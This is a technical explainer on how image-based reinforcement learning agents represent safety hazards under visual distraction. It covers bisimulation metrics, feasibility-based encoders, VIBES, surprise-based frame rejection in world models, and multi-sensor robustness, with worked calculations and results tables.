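$$d(s_i,s_j)=\max_{a}\;(1-\rho)\,\big|R(s_i,a)-R(s_j,a)\big|+\rho\,W_1\big(P(\cdot\mid s_i,a),\,P(\cdot\mid s_j,a);\,d\big)$$

Here R is the reward, P is the distribution over next states, and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to the future. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. That work is measured using d, so the definition is recursive. Two states are far apart if their immediate rewards differ or if they lead to states that are far apart.

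The maximum over all actions is impractical for a robot with continuous controls. Zhang and colleagues' method, deep bisimulation for control (DBC), uses the actions that the agent actually took. It draws a batch of stored steps, pairs each with another from a shuffled copy, and trains the encoder to minimise

$$J=\Big(\|z_i-z_j\|_1-|r_i-r_j|-\gamma\,W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid\bar z_i,a_i),\,\hat P(\cdot\mid\bar z_j,a_j)\big)\Big)^2$$

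where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the latent states, a bar marks a value that the optimiser holds fixed, and $\hat P$ is a learned model that predicts the next latent state as a Gaussian distribution. For Gaussians, $W_2$ has a simple formula in terms of their means and covariances. Suppose two rewards differ by 0.5, the predicted next states are 2 apart, and γ is 0.99. The two latent states should then be 0.5 + 1.98 = 2.48 apart. If they are 3 apart, the loss is about 0.27, and training pulls them closer together. Nothing in this loss refers to pixels.

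SLAC, the reconstruction-based agent that Safe SLAC extends, generally did best on simulated control tasks with plain backgrounds. When natural videos replaced the backgrounds, DBC did substantially better than the other methods. DBC also generalised to natural videos after training only with coloured circles drifting behind the robot. These experiments measured reward and set no safety limit for the agents.

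A simulated highway test gives some information about safety. The agent had to drive as far as possible among 20 other vehicles, and collisions reduced its reward. Zhang and colleagues averaged these results over 100 episodes:

| Agent | Distance driven (m) | Crash intensity |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, no added representation loss | 123.2 | 4,604 |
| DeepMDP | 106.7 | 1,958 |
| DBC | 179.0 | 2,673 |

DeepMDP trains its latent state to predict the reward and the next latent state. DBC drove farthest and crashed harder than DeepMDP, but its crash intensity per metre was lower (14.9 against 18.4). The reward function may explain why a longer drive with harder crashes counted as a success. It adds about 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.0001 for each newton-second of impact. If crash intensity is the total impact in an episode, DBC's crashes cancelled the reward from about 27 centimetres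 of driving. Such a reward provides little training signal for distinguishing a light collision from a heavy one, except that either may stop the car.

### A hazard and a harmless patch

Now take two arenas that are identical except for a circle on the floor in front of the robot. In one arena the circle is a non-physical hazard, with a cost of 1 for every step inside it. In the other it is harmless paint. Whatever the robot does, it earns the same reward and moves in the same way in both. Let D be the largest distance between any two matching states, one from each arena. The rewards never differ, and matching states always lead to matching states, so with the reward difference at full weight and the future discounted by γ,

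$$D\le 0+\gamma D$$

Because γ is below 1, D must be zero. An encoder that learned this metric perfectly would give both arenas the same latent state, so a policy that acts on that state could not avoid the hazard without also avoiding the paint.

A bisimulation encoder can ignore hazards even when training succeeds. Zhang and colleagues prove that a bisimulation representation encodes the causal ancestors of the reward, meaning everything that influences reward now or later. They note that an encoder trained on walking would ignore objects that the robot had to pick up in a later task. For the same reason, it would ignore a hazard that incurs cost without blocking the robot. It would encode a solid pillar, because the pillar stops the robot and so affects the reward.

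The obvious repair is to add a cost difference with a weight w:

$$d_c(s_i,s_j)=|r_i-r_j|+w\,|c_i-c_j|+\gamma\,W\big(P(\cdot\mid s_i),\,P(\cdot\mid s_j);\,d_c\big)$$

Suppose the robot drives straight on in both arenas, the hazard takes 20 steps to cross, and γ is 0.99. At the rim, the distance between the two states is

$$w\,\big(1+0.99+\dots+0.99^{19}\big)=w\,\frac{1-0.99^{20}}{1-0.99}\approx 18.2\,w$$

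Ten steps before the rim, the distance is still 0.99¹⁰ × 18.2w ≈ 16.5w, so the encoder has to distinguish the hazard from the paint while the robot can still turn. The painted circle and bare floor remain at distance zero, as do two frames with different videos on the wall.

The same metric could also help with new hazard colours. A blue hazard and an orange one have the same cost and the same effect on movement, so the metric assigns them a distance of zero without anyone specifying that colour is irrelevant. But the encoder can learn this only if hazards of both colours appear in training.

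Separate reward and cost terms with a fixed w avoid two problems with applying the original metric to the penalised reward r − λc that Lagrangian agents already use. First, reward and cost can cancel out. With λ at 0.5, a step that brings a reward of 0.5 and a cost of 1 has the same penalised reward as a step that brings neither. Second, the Lagrange multiplier λ can fall to zero when the agent is well within its budget, which would remove the hazard from the metric. However, w still has to suit the scale of the rewards.

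### When avoidance separates them

A policy that already avoids hazards can separate the two arenas without any cost term. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, analyse the on-policy form of the metric, which averages rewards and next states over the actions that the current policy π chooses:

$$d_\pi(s_i,s_j)=|r_i^{\pi}-r_j^{\pi}|+\gamma\,W_1\big(P^{\pi}(\cdot\mid s_i),\,P^{\pi}(\cdot\mid s_j);\,d_\pi\big)$$

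If the policy drives straight over the paint but turns 45 degrees away from the hazard, a 2 cm step takes the robot 2 cm towards the goal in the arena with the paint and 1.4 cm in the arena with the hazard. The rewards and next positions then differ, so the distance is no longer zero.

This can preserve a distinction that the latent state already contains, but it can't easily create one. Because the policy acts on the latent state, it must behave identically in both arenas if the encoder gives them the same latent state, and the on-policy distance then stays at zero. Something else has to separate the arenas first. In DBC, the reward critic's loss also trains the encoder, and a cost critic's loss could do the same for hazards. In Safe SLAC, the world model's cost head already does this. The distinction may also fade if λ drops and the policy starts to drive through hazards again. This reasoning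 follows from the metric's definition. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong's experiments don't test it, because they measure only reward.

### SAIR

Lesy and colleagues designed SAIR (Safety-Aware Invariant Representations) for this problem. It learns a bisimulation-based latent state and accounts for safety in the constrained setting.

SAIR's project page doesn't specify the size of the claimed advantage on Distracting Safety Gymnasium under dynamic distractions, which methods SAIR outperformed, or whether the gain was in reward, cost or both. It also doesn't give SAIR's loss, so the cost-weighted distance above illustrates the general idea and may not match SAIR's formula. The claim still deserves attention because SAIR is a constrained agent tested with visual distractors, a combination that the other methods described here lack.

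SAIR's weights are public, so an experimenter could check what information its latent state keeps by rendering the same scene with a hazard, with a harmless patch, and with several backgrounds. If the patch has the same colour and shape as the hazard, the two look identical in a single frame, so even a perfect encoder should treat them alike. If the patch is a visibly different colour, the latent state should change when the hazard replaces the patch and stay nearly the same when the background changes.

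*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* instead adds learned safety features to the state features that the policy already receives. In principle, this keeps safety information separate, so one distance does not have to serve both purposes.

### Feasibility instead of total cost

A cost term is only as informative as the costs the agent encounters, and those are rare. Cen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility Consistent Representation Learning for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the usual estimate of future cost with a target that is easier to learn. Their method, FCSRL, works with costs of 0 or 1 and defines a feasibility score as the largest discounted cost ahead:

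$$F^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\max_t\,\gamma^t c_t\Big]$$

A high score means danger, despite the name. As γ approaches 1, the score approaches the probability of at least one violation in the rest of the episode.

Suppose one robot will reach a hazard in ten steps and spend 20 steps crossing it, while another will reach it in ten steps and clip its edge for two. With a cost of 1 per step inside the hazard and γ = 0.99, their discounted future costs are 16.5 and 1.8, but their feasibility scores are both 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. To predict feasibility, the encoder only has to keep enough information to estimate whether the robot will enter the hazard, and how soon. Predicting the cost also requires an estimate of how long the robot will stay inside. During the 20-step crossing, the discounted future cost falls from 18.2 to 1, while the feasibility score stays at 1 until the robot leaves.

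Cen and colleagues prove that, along any single trajectory, the feasibility score changes no more per step, on average, than the discounted cost. The score is a maximum over costs and the discounted cost is a sum, so the two are equal when a trajectory has only one costly step, and the score has an advantage only when costs repeat. When they plotted both targets across part of the PointGoal2 arena, the peaks in the feasibility score matched four obstacles, while the cost estimate was noisier.

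FCSRL trains a small network $\tilde f$ to predict the score from the latent state. Its target is

$$\max\big\{c_t,\;\gamma\,\tilde f(\bar z_{t+1})\big\}$$

where $\bar z_{t+1}$ comes from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. For costs of 0 or 1, this is the same rule that Recovery RL uses for its risk critic, except that FCSRL's prediction does not take the action as an input. Recovery RL uses the estimate to decide which policy should act. FCSRL uses it to shape the encoder, and a standard Lagrangian algorithm then learns the policy and the critics from the resulting latent state. A second loss trains the latent state to predict its own values over the next four steps. There is no decoder.

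Cen and colleagues tested FCSRL with image observations on CarGoal1, PointButton1 and PointGoal2, measuring reward and cost. All the agents used the same Lagrangian algorithm and network structure but learned their representations differently. With CURL, which trains the encoder to match two augmented copies of an image, the policy was so conservative on CarGoal1 that its reward and cost were both close to zero. The SPR agent, whose representation is trained to match predicted and actual latent states without a cost signal, violated the constraint on PointButton1 and PointGoal2. FCSRL and a version that predicted discounted cost instead of feasibility both did well, and Cen and colleagues judge FCSRL the better one from the learning curves.

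These experiments measure cost directly in constrained agents, and their results support training an encoder on a safety signal. They don't test robustness to visual change, because the agents were trained and evaluated on ordinary images.

The numerical ablation comes from tasks in which the agent received measurements of the state instead of images. The cost limit was 10.

| Version | PointGoal2 reward | PointGoal2 cost | PointButton1 reward | PointButton1 cost |
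|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FCSRL | 12.7 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 9.8 |
| No latent prediction | 10.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 | 9.6 |
| No feasibility loss | 7.1 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 10.2 |
| Policy receives only the latent state | 5.9 | 9.7 | 7.3 | 9.6 |

Removing the feasibility loss barely changed the cost but reduced the reward on PointGoal2 by 44 per cent. This is because the Lagrange multiplier makes an agent with poor hazard perception more cautious, which reduces its reward. A constrained agent's cost on training images is therefore a poor measure of how well its encoder represents hazards.

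In the last row, the policy received only the latent state, without the raw measurements that the other versions included. It lost more than half its reward on PointGoal2, which Cen and colleagues attribute partly to missing information about reward. An agent that works from images has no such measurements to supplement its latent state.

A linear model predicted feasibility more accurately from FCSRL's latent states than from the rival method's, with an error of 0.139 against 0.217. For discounted future cost, the errors were nearly equal, at 17.6 for FCSRL and 17.3 for the rival method. The feasibility loss therefore made feasibility easier to predict without clearly improving the estimate of total cost, which is the quantity the budget limits.

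### Rare signals and collapsing distances

Bisimulation has its own trouble with rare signals. Early in training, an agent whose reward is almost always zero finds that nearly all states have the same reward and lead to states with the same reward. The on-policy metric then has a valid but useless solution in which every distance is zero and the encoder gives every image the same latent state. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong call this embedding collapse. For deterministic environments with a stable distribution of states, they prove that

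$$\text{mean distance}=\frac{\text{mean difference in reward}}{1-\gamma}$$

when the reward difference has a weight of 1 and γ discounts the future.

The same calculation applies to a cost term with a weight of 1. If a share p of steps has a cost of 1 and the rest have a cost of 0, two random steps differ in cost by 2p(1 − p) on average. An agent on a budget of 25 in 1,000 steps has p = 0.025, and with γ at 0.99 the cost term adds about 4.9 to the mean distance. On SafeDreamer's budget of 2, p is 0.002 and the cost term adds only 0.4. A batch of 128 random pairs would include about six that differ in cost for the first agent, while only about 40 per cent of batches would include any for the second. Drawing more pairs that include an unsafe step would help, much as LAMBDA gives unsafe steps a higher weight.

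Distances between latent states can also grow without limit, because the encoder's targets depend on a learned model. If the model's predictions always spread the latent states farther apart, each new set of targets is larger than the last. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prevent this by capping the length of the latent vector. On a version of the pole-balancing task with very sparse rewards, DBC's latent states exploded in size and its performance collapsed, while the capped version reached the maximum score.

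To prevent collapse, they add an intrinsic reward for situations that the model predicts badly, and an inverse-dynamics loss, which trains the encoder so that the agent's action between two frames can be predicted from their latent states. Their agent then learned a sparse-reward task from images with video backgrounds, while DBC made no progress on the same task. This test, too, measured only reward. Neither addition obviously suits non-physical hazards. A robot's action can be worked out from its motion, which is the same on hazard and floor, so the inverse-dynamics loss does not train the encoder to keep information about the hazard. An intrinsic reward for surprising places could also lead the robot into hazards more often during training.

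*Sequential Action-Induced Invariant Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also identifies sparse rewards as a limitation of bisimulation methods. Its method, SAR, keeps the parts of the observation that respond to the agent's actions. This removes a moving background, but it could also remove a hazard painted on the floor, which responds to actions only when the robot's movement changes the view.

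Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that removing information that seems unrelated to the task could lead to unsafe decisions in situations the agent hasn't met.

### How much the metric contributes

DBC's original results have not held up well in broader comparisons. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni et al., 2025) compared five metric-learning methods with SAC and DeepMDP in 370 combinations of task and distraction. DBC consistently did worst in the main benchmark. SAC and DeepMDP, which use no bisimulation distance, performed well, although the metric-based method RAP did best on most image tasks. Greyscale background videos, the usual test in earlier work, were little harder than plain backgrounds for SAC and DeepMDP. Random noise in the background pixels was the hardest setting.

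Luo and colleagues then isolated the metric loss by training an extra encoder on it alone, while an ordinary SAC agent collected the data. This encoder filtered out some of the noise, but less than one trained to predict its own next latent state. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in a network layer, often mattered more than the metric. On one task with noisy state measurements, it raised DeepMDP's score from 168 to 926 but left DBC's at about 96.

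To measure filtering directly, they introduced the denoising factor:

$$\mathrm{DF}=\frac{\mathrm{Neg}-\mathrm{Pos}}{\mathrm{Neg}+\mathrm{Pos}}$$

Pos is the average latent distance between observations that share the same task-relevant state but have different noise, and Neg is the average distance between random observations. A perfect encoder scores 1. An encoder that keeps the robot's position but discards every hazard would still place random observations far apart and score well, so a high score does not show that the encoder keeps the information needed for safety. A version for constrained agents would need negative pairs that differ only in a hazard.

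*Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation* (2022) is somewhat more favourable, finding that bisimulation improved results beyond data augmentation in some environments but not all.

These comparisons all measure reward or filtering, so they do not show whether a cost-aware metric would be better at keeping hazards in the representation. They do suggest testing such a metric against an agent that has layer normalisation but no metric, and that predicts its next latent state, reward and cost. If that agent kept its cost as low as SAIR's under moving distractions, the bisimulation distance would be unnecessary. FCSRL's results from images show that a constrained agent can learn without a decoder. But leaving out the decoder is not always safe, because SafeDreamer's cost did not fall when Huang and colleagues removed its reconstruction loss.

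### Variational bisimulation

Freed and colleagues avoid distances altogether. Their method, VIBES, replaces the reconstruction loss in a Dreamer-style world model and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t\left[\log\frac{\hat p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})}{\hat p_{\mathrm{adv}}(z_t\mid \text{full history})}+\log\hat p(r_t\mid z_t,a_t)\right]$$

The first term compares two predictions of the next latent state, one based only on the previous latent state and action, and one from an adversary, a network that also has access to every earlier image and action. If the adversary predicts better, the latent state is missing information that its own future values depend on, and training pushes the encoder to restore it. With an ideal adversary, the first term averages at most zero, and it reaches zero only when no such information is missing. The second term trains the latent state to predict reward.

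Freed and colleagues prove that when such a perfect solution exists, the best encoder groups histories into a bisimulation. This result doesn't guarantee that the encoder removes distractors, because an encoder that kept all information would also satisfy it. The pressure to discard information comes from adding fixed noise to a latent vector of limited length, which restricts how much the vector can hold.

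VIBES was tested on the Distracting Control Suite with background videos that the agents had not seen in training. The table gives the average reward over six tasks and the reward on Reacher-easy, where an arm has to reach a randomly placed goal.

| Method | Average | Reacher-easy |
|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 930 |
| VIBES without the adversarial term | 606 | 925 |
| VIBES with image reconstruction instead | 417 | 360 |
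| DreamerV3 | 277 | 332 |
| SAR | 173 | 108 |
| DBC | 68 | 89 |

Replacing the objective with reconstruction cut the average by 41 per cent, which is good evidence that reconstruction wastes capacity when the background keeps moving. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods represent the goal in Reacher-easy poorly because they emphasise what the agent's actions influence, and the goal stays where it is. VIBES keeps the goal because the goal determines the reward. A stationary hazard is also unaffected by the agent's actions, but it lacks the goal's connection to reward.

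VIBES showed no advantage over DreamerV3 when backgrounds were static. On two robot-arm tasks set in photographed rooms, VIBES scored 562 and 757, while a version of DreamerV3 with about three times as many parameters scored 607 and 851. The differences were not statistically significant. When Freed and colleagues matched similar latent states on the first task, 41 per cent of DreamerV3's matches came from the same room, compared with 8 per cent for VIBES. DreamerV3's latent state depended heavily on the room but still contained the information needed to control the arm. Background information does harm mainly when it displaces other information, so a constrained agent in a plain arena may have little reason to give up reconstruction.

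All of these scores are rewards, and Freed and colleagues list the dependence on a single reward function as a limitation: VIBES discards information that doesn't influence it. For a constrained agent, the natural extension would add a term for the cost,

$$\log\hat p(c_t\mid z_t,a_t)$$

and treat reward and cost as one two-part signal. The proof should carry over, since it requires only that the latent state predict whatever signal defines the groups. The hazard and the painted circle would then belong to different groups. The adversarial term might also help with hazards that have gone out of view, because the adversary could use an earlier image in which the hazard was visible. But the latent state has limited room, and a rare cost contributes little to the total, so the hazard could still lose its place to details that improve the reward prediction slightly on every step.

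### Splitting the image, or comparing views

Task-informed abstractions, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2021, keep reconstruction but divide it between two world models. One model learns to predict reward, the other learns features that carry no information about reward, and together they reconstruct the image. The policy uses only the first model. In a constrained agent, a non-physical hazard could easily end up in the second model, since encoding it helps reconstruct the image but doesn't help predict reward. To prevent this, the second model's features would have to carry no information about cost either. On the two robot-arm tasks, Freed and colleagues list rewards of 274 and 47 for this method, from only three training runs.

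VIBR, a view-invariant value learning method by Dupuis and colleagues, trains the reward critic to be equally accurate across several views of the same state. A constrained agent would need to train its cost critic the same way. Otherwise, it could estimate reward consistently in every view and still predict a low cost for the hazard whenever the background changed. The cost critic could also predict near-zero cost for the hazard in every view, so training would have to compare its predictions with the true cost as well as with each other.

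## Rejecting corrupted frames and adding other sensors

Augmentation and representation learning prepare the encoder during training. An agent with a world model can also check images at deployment, because the model predicts the next latent state before the image arrives. If the image differs greatly from the prediction, the agent can ignore it and rely on another camera or on the prediction alone. This method, which Zollicoffer and colleagues developed for DreamerV3, can keep glare or noise out of the latent state, but it can't provide information about a hazard that no usable image has shown. An extra sensor can provide that information if it keeps working when the camera fails.

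### Choosing the least surprising views

Surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the latent state $z_t$ that DreamerV3 infers with the new image $x_t$ and the one it predicts from its memory $h_t$ alone:

$$S_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_t)\big)$$

Safe SLAC and SafeDreamer minimise a similar term during training, whereas here the agent calculates it after training to detect problems with the image. Zollicoffer and colleagues found that surprise rose with noise strength in both driving and Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

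With several views, the agent looks for the combination with the lowest surprise. It first runs the world model on each view alone, with the others blanked out, and ranks the views by surprise. It then removes views from the full set one at a time, starting with the most surprising, and calculates the surprise of the remaining views after each removal. The policy acts on the latent state with the lowest surprise. For seven inputs, this takes up to 14 runs of the model, compared with 128 to test every combination. In three driving tasks, this method usually scored about as well as testing them all.

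A blank view would raise the surprise of a world model trained only with every view present. Zollicoffer and colleagues therefore blanked a random number of views at each training step, leaving at least one visible. Agents trained this way learned more slowly at first but finished with similar or slightly higher scores.

The least surprising view isn't always the most accurate one. Suppose part of the latent state records whether a hazard lies ahead, and memory puts the probability at 5 per cent. A clean front camera then shows a hazard coming into view, which raises the probability to 95 per cent. The surprise from this entry is

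$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.95}\approx 2.65$$

A second camera that points elsewhere does not change the probability from 5 per cent, so its surprise is zero. The agent would therefore mask the front camera, the only one that shows the hazard.

Real latent states have many entries, and heavy noise probably disturbs most of them, so it should usually cause more surprise than one new hazard. The risk of dropping the view that shows the hazard is greatest when every camera is clean. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe the selection as a response to abnormally high surprise, which would limit this risk, but the algorithm they list has no surprise threshold and always drops at least one view.

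*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) uses "novelty" for a sudden change in either how things look or how the world behaves. An agent should often respond to these in opposite ways. It should discount a smeared image but believe a clear image of a new obstacle, and it can't tell the two apart by how surprising they are.

### Three views in Safety-Gymnasium

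Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the method on PointGoal1, PointButton1 and CarGoal1. The agent had three overlapping views: an overhead view of the whole map, one from the front of the robot and one from a dashboard camera. The corruptions were Gaussian noise, glare, occlusion and jitter (random changes in brightness or contrast). At least one view always stayed clean. Each data point covers 15,000 steps, equivalent to 15 episodes.

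The comparison included an ordinary DreamerV3 agent, one trained with Gaussian noise, and one trained with random masking but no way of choosing which views to mask. Zollicoffer and colleagues report that surprise-based selection was consistently the most robust in score. The safety result is less clear because they plot the ratio of score to cost, which can improve even while cost rises. In the main text they call their method's ratio competitive with the others, but in the supplement they describe consistent improvements on all three tasks. They give charts but no table of rewards or costs, and the ratios don't show whether any agent would have stayed within a cost budget of 25.

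The agents were probably trained without a safety constraint. Zollicoffer and colleagues mention SafeDreamer as a baseline and take some settings from it, but they describe a plain DreamerV3 world model, which predicts the image, the reward and whether the episode continues. (The symbol c in their equations stands for continuation, not cost.) The environment returned a cost, but they describe no cost critic, Lagrange multiplier or cost budget, or anything else in training that would have led the agents to reduce it.

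The test is also easier than many real failures because one view is always clean. If that is the overhead view, it shows every hazard in the arena even when the other two are corrupted.

In tests in the driving simulator CARLA, up to five inputs failed at once. The ordinary agent's score often fell to near zero or below, while the agent that selected views lost little, except under lag, which hurt every method. The inputs included lidar and several overhead maps drawn by the simulator, showing traffic signals or the planned route. A real car would have to build some of these maps from its own sensors, so a camera fault could corrupt them too.

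### Rejecting frames from a single camera

In the single-camera version by Zollicoffer and colleagues, the agent encodes each frame without using its memory, reconstructs the frame from the resulting latent state, and measures the average error per pixel. A frame fails if this error is more than five standard deviations above the average for normal frames. The agent then tries to clean the frame by reconstructing it using its memory, and checks it again. If the frame still fails, the agent has no other camera to use, so it discards the frame and acts on the latent state predicted by its world model. When it next accepts a frame, it realigns its memory with what the frame shows.

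Averaging the error over the whole frame can miss a small fault in a dangerous place. For example, if normal frames have an average error of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.004, the threshold is 0.04. A 12-by-12-pixel smear covers 3.5 per cent of a 64-by-64 image. Even if the model redraws every smeared pixel with an error of 0.5, the average rises by less than 0.018 and the agent accepts the frame, although the smear can completely hide an 8-by-8-pixel hazard. The agent may also discard a clear view of a repainted hazard that fills half the image, because the hazard looks so unfamiliar.

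Zollicoffer and colleagues tested frame rejection in CARLA and measured driving reward, not cost. On a four-lane road, frame rejection earned the highest reward under every corruption, ahead of ordinary DreamerV3, a median filter and HRSSM, a world model designed to suppress noise.

Corrupting a larger share of frames did more harm to the agent that rejects frames than corrupting them more strongly, possibly because it lengthened the gaps between clean frames. If a share p of frames is corrupted at random, a run of corrupted frames lasts 1/(1 − p) frames on average, which is 4 frames at 75 per cent and 8 at 87.5 per cent. The chance that ten given frames in a row are all corrupted rises from 6 to 26 per cent between those two levels. Further damage to a frame that the agent already rejects has no effect, but each additional rejected frame lengthens the time the agent spends without images.

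The choice of detector matters a great deal. Zollicoffer and colleagues tried two alternatives to reconstruction error: surprise, and an image classifier trained on 200,000 frames with and without Gaussian noise. These are the average driving rewards on the four-lane road:

| Detector | Corrupted frames | Gaussian noise | Chromatic aberration | Jitter | Glare | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
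| Classifier | 75% | 571.9 | −188.4 | −466.1 | −578.1 | 483.5 |
| Surprise | 75% | 241.7 | 105.5 | 71.7 | 100.4 | 275.6 |
| Classifier | 87.5% | 391.2 | −439.1 | −1,237.0 | −717.2 | 228.6 |
| Surprise | 87.5% | 164.1 | −18.1 | 39.2 | 55.1 | 257.5 |

The classifier did best on the noise it was trained on and badly under glare, even though a person would notice the whitened frames at once. It still did reasonably well with occlusion at 75 per cent, so it can sometimes handle a corruption it wasn't trained on. Under Gaussian noise, the surprise detector's reward was less than half the classifier's, but it never fell far below zero under any corruption. Scores varied widely between runs (the classifier's glare score was −578.1 ± 633.9), so the smaller gaps are weak evidence of a real difference. A designer worried about safety would probably prefer the surprise detector because its failures were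 milder, but the rewards don't show whether a low-scoring car crashed, left its lane or stood still.

The cleaning step made less difference. Blending the frame with the image the world model predicted beat Restormer, an off-the-shelf image-restoration network, in nine of ten comparisons. But when a hazard has just appeared where the model predicted bare floor, an equal blend halves the hazard's contrast.

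Zollicoffer and colleagues also applied rejection to Cosmos, a large world model that generates video. When 75 per cent of the input frames were corrupted, a video quality score rose from 0.755 to 0.810 with rejection. The score measures how good the generated video looks and doesn't measure how safely a robot would act on it.

### What prediction cannot supply

While the agent rejects frames, its predictions drift from the true state. If the world model underestimates each 2 cm step by 5 per cent, after 100 steps it places the robot 10 cm short of its true position. This error exceeds a 5 cm margin around a hazard.

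*SafeDojo*, which trains a constrained VLA model inside a world model, lists as a limitation that this drift makes long-range cost estimates less reliable. In tests on one task with uncorrupted images, the collision-free success rate was 36 per cent when reward and cost were estimated from predicted futures alone, and 48 per cent when they were estimated from the current latent state and the proposed actions.

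A better world model would reduce drift, but it couldn't reveal a hazard that no accepted image has shown. Two arenas might look identical until glare begins, even though one has a hazard that would have come into view a moment later. The agent has the same memory in both, so it can't steer around the hazard in one without making the same detour in the other. At best, the model has learned that hazards are common, and the agent slows down.

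Zollicoffer and colleagues accept this limit. They intend rejection to keep the latent state stable so that a separate policy can act cautiously, such as by pulling over. In one demonstration, an agent with no such response failed every time. Imposing a response lowered the failure rate to 63.29 per cent, and their method lowered it to 7.69 per cent. They don't define failure or state the number of runs. One failure in 13 runs would give 7.69 per cent, so the sample may have been small. Still, this result bears more directly on safety than the driving rewards do.

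### Segmentation and depth in HASARD

An additional input can show the agent things that its colour image does not. Tomilin and colleagues ran two such experiments in HASARD. In the first, they replaced the camera image with a segmented one, which gives each type of object a fixed colour. Level 2 of Armament Burden has 14 such types, including seven weapons and four obstacles. PPOPID, a constrained agent, earned 21 per cent more reward from segmented images at a similar cost. As with FCSRL, better perception mainly increased the constrained agent's reward.

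The second experiment used level 2 of Precipice Plunge, where the agent has to judge how far it can safely drop. Adding a depth channel, which gives the distance to the object at each pixel, to the colour image raised reward by 34 per cent. However, the agent was trained with unconstrained PPO, so the gain shows that depth helped it descend but doesn't show that it fell less.

During training, both inputs came from the game engine's ground-truth data, and Tomilin and colleagues did not corrupt the images in either experiment. The results therefore show how much perfect labels and distances help an agent learn. A real robot would usually have to compute the segmentation from its camera image. If fog led the network to label a hazard as floor, the agent would see clear floor, without the haze that might have made it cautious.

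### Thermal cameras in the dark

*Safe-Night VLA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds a thermal camera and a depth camera to a robot arm controlled by a VLA model. A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects emit, so it works in the dark. The tasks depend on things a colour camera can't show reliably: which of two identical bottles holds hot water, where a warm object is buried in cat litter, and whether a box is real or a mirror reflection. Common glass weakens infrared radiation, which suppresses the reflection in the thermal image.

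Yu and colleagues trained the robot on 600 demonstrations. They turned heat and depth data into false-colour images so that a vision encoder trained on ordinary images could process them without further training. They applied random crops, noise, and changes in brightness and colour only to the ordinary colour images, which encouraged the policy to rely on heat and depth. They report that the full system outperformed versions that had only colour images.

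Yu and colleagues simulated darkness by dimming the colour images in software. The room itself didn't change, so the heat and depth inputs stayed intact, and the test was narrower than a real night. The researchers point out that a thermal camera can't distinguish an object from its background when both are the same temperature. A vase at room temperature, or a hazard painted on the floor, might not stand out in a thermal image at any time of day.

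This system isn't a constrained agent, since it learned by imitation without a cost budget. Its safety comes from a filter that adjusts each movement before the arm carries it out. With h(q) for the clearance between the arm and the nearest modelled obstacle at joint angles q, and Δq for the change in those angles, the filter requires

$$\nabla h(q)^{\top}\Delta q+\gamma\,h(q)\ge 0$$

Like the barrier that Zhan and colleagues trained, this limits how fast the arm may approach danger. If γ is 0.2, the arm may move 2 cm closer to an obstacle 10 cm away, but only 1 cm closer to one 5 cm away.

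The filter uses measured joint angles and a geometric model of the workspace, so darkness doesn't weaken it. But it doesn't protect against obstacles missing from the model, and Yu and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only if the geometry is correct. If the policy keeps proposing the same unsafe movement, the filter may keep blocking it, which could leave the arm stuck.

### Sensors that fail together

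A second sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons than the camera. Let c be the probability that a single cause blinds both sensors to a hazard, and q the probability that each one misses it otherwise. If those other misses are independent, then

$$P(\text{both miss})=c+(1-c)\,q^2$$

Suppose that each sensor misses 10 per cent of hazards and that the robot avoids any hazard that either sensor detects. If the misses are independent, the robot fails to detect 1 per cent of hazards. If half of each sensor's misses come from a shared cause, that cause has probability c = 0.05, each sensor otherwise misses with probability q ≈ 0.053, and the robot fails to detect about 5.3 per cent. With ten hazards per episode and a cost of 10 for each one missed, the expected cost is 10 with one sensor, 1 with two independent sensors and 5.3 with two that share a cause of failure. Adding a third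 sensor affected by the same cause could not bring the miss rate below 5 per cent.

Zollicoffer and colleagues use sensors that carry different data, or different representations of one sensor's data, because duplicate sensors would suffer the same failures. Representations computed from one camera can still share its faults, though. Their driving and Safety-Gymnasium tests guaranteed at least one clean input, so they didn't cover a failure of every sensor at once. If every view were corrupted, the algorithm would still choose the combination with the lowest surprise.

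Zollicoffer and colleagues' experiment in Crafter, a survival game, comes closer to a failure shared across sensors. The agent received six representations of the game, including a colour picture, a greyscale copy and a map of dangers. When the researchers turned the grass yellow, this mainly affected the colour picture, and masking the surprising representations one by one seemed to help. They also added a creature that attacked the agent but looked harmless on the danger map. The creature affected several representations at once, and relying on a single one seemed to work better. The agent also had a record of its own health, but this would reflect an attack only after the harm was done.

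Physical sensors also share causes of failure. Yu and colleagues used a camera that captured colour and depth from a single housing, so one splash of mud could block both inputs. A slow onboard computer could delay every sensor on a robot. A thermal camera mounted elsewhere might avoid the mud, but it would detect only hazards warmer or colder than their surroundings.
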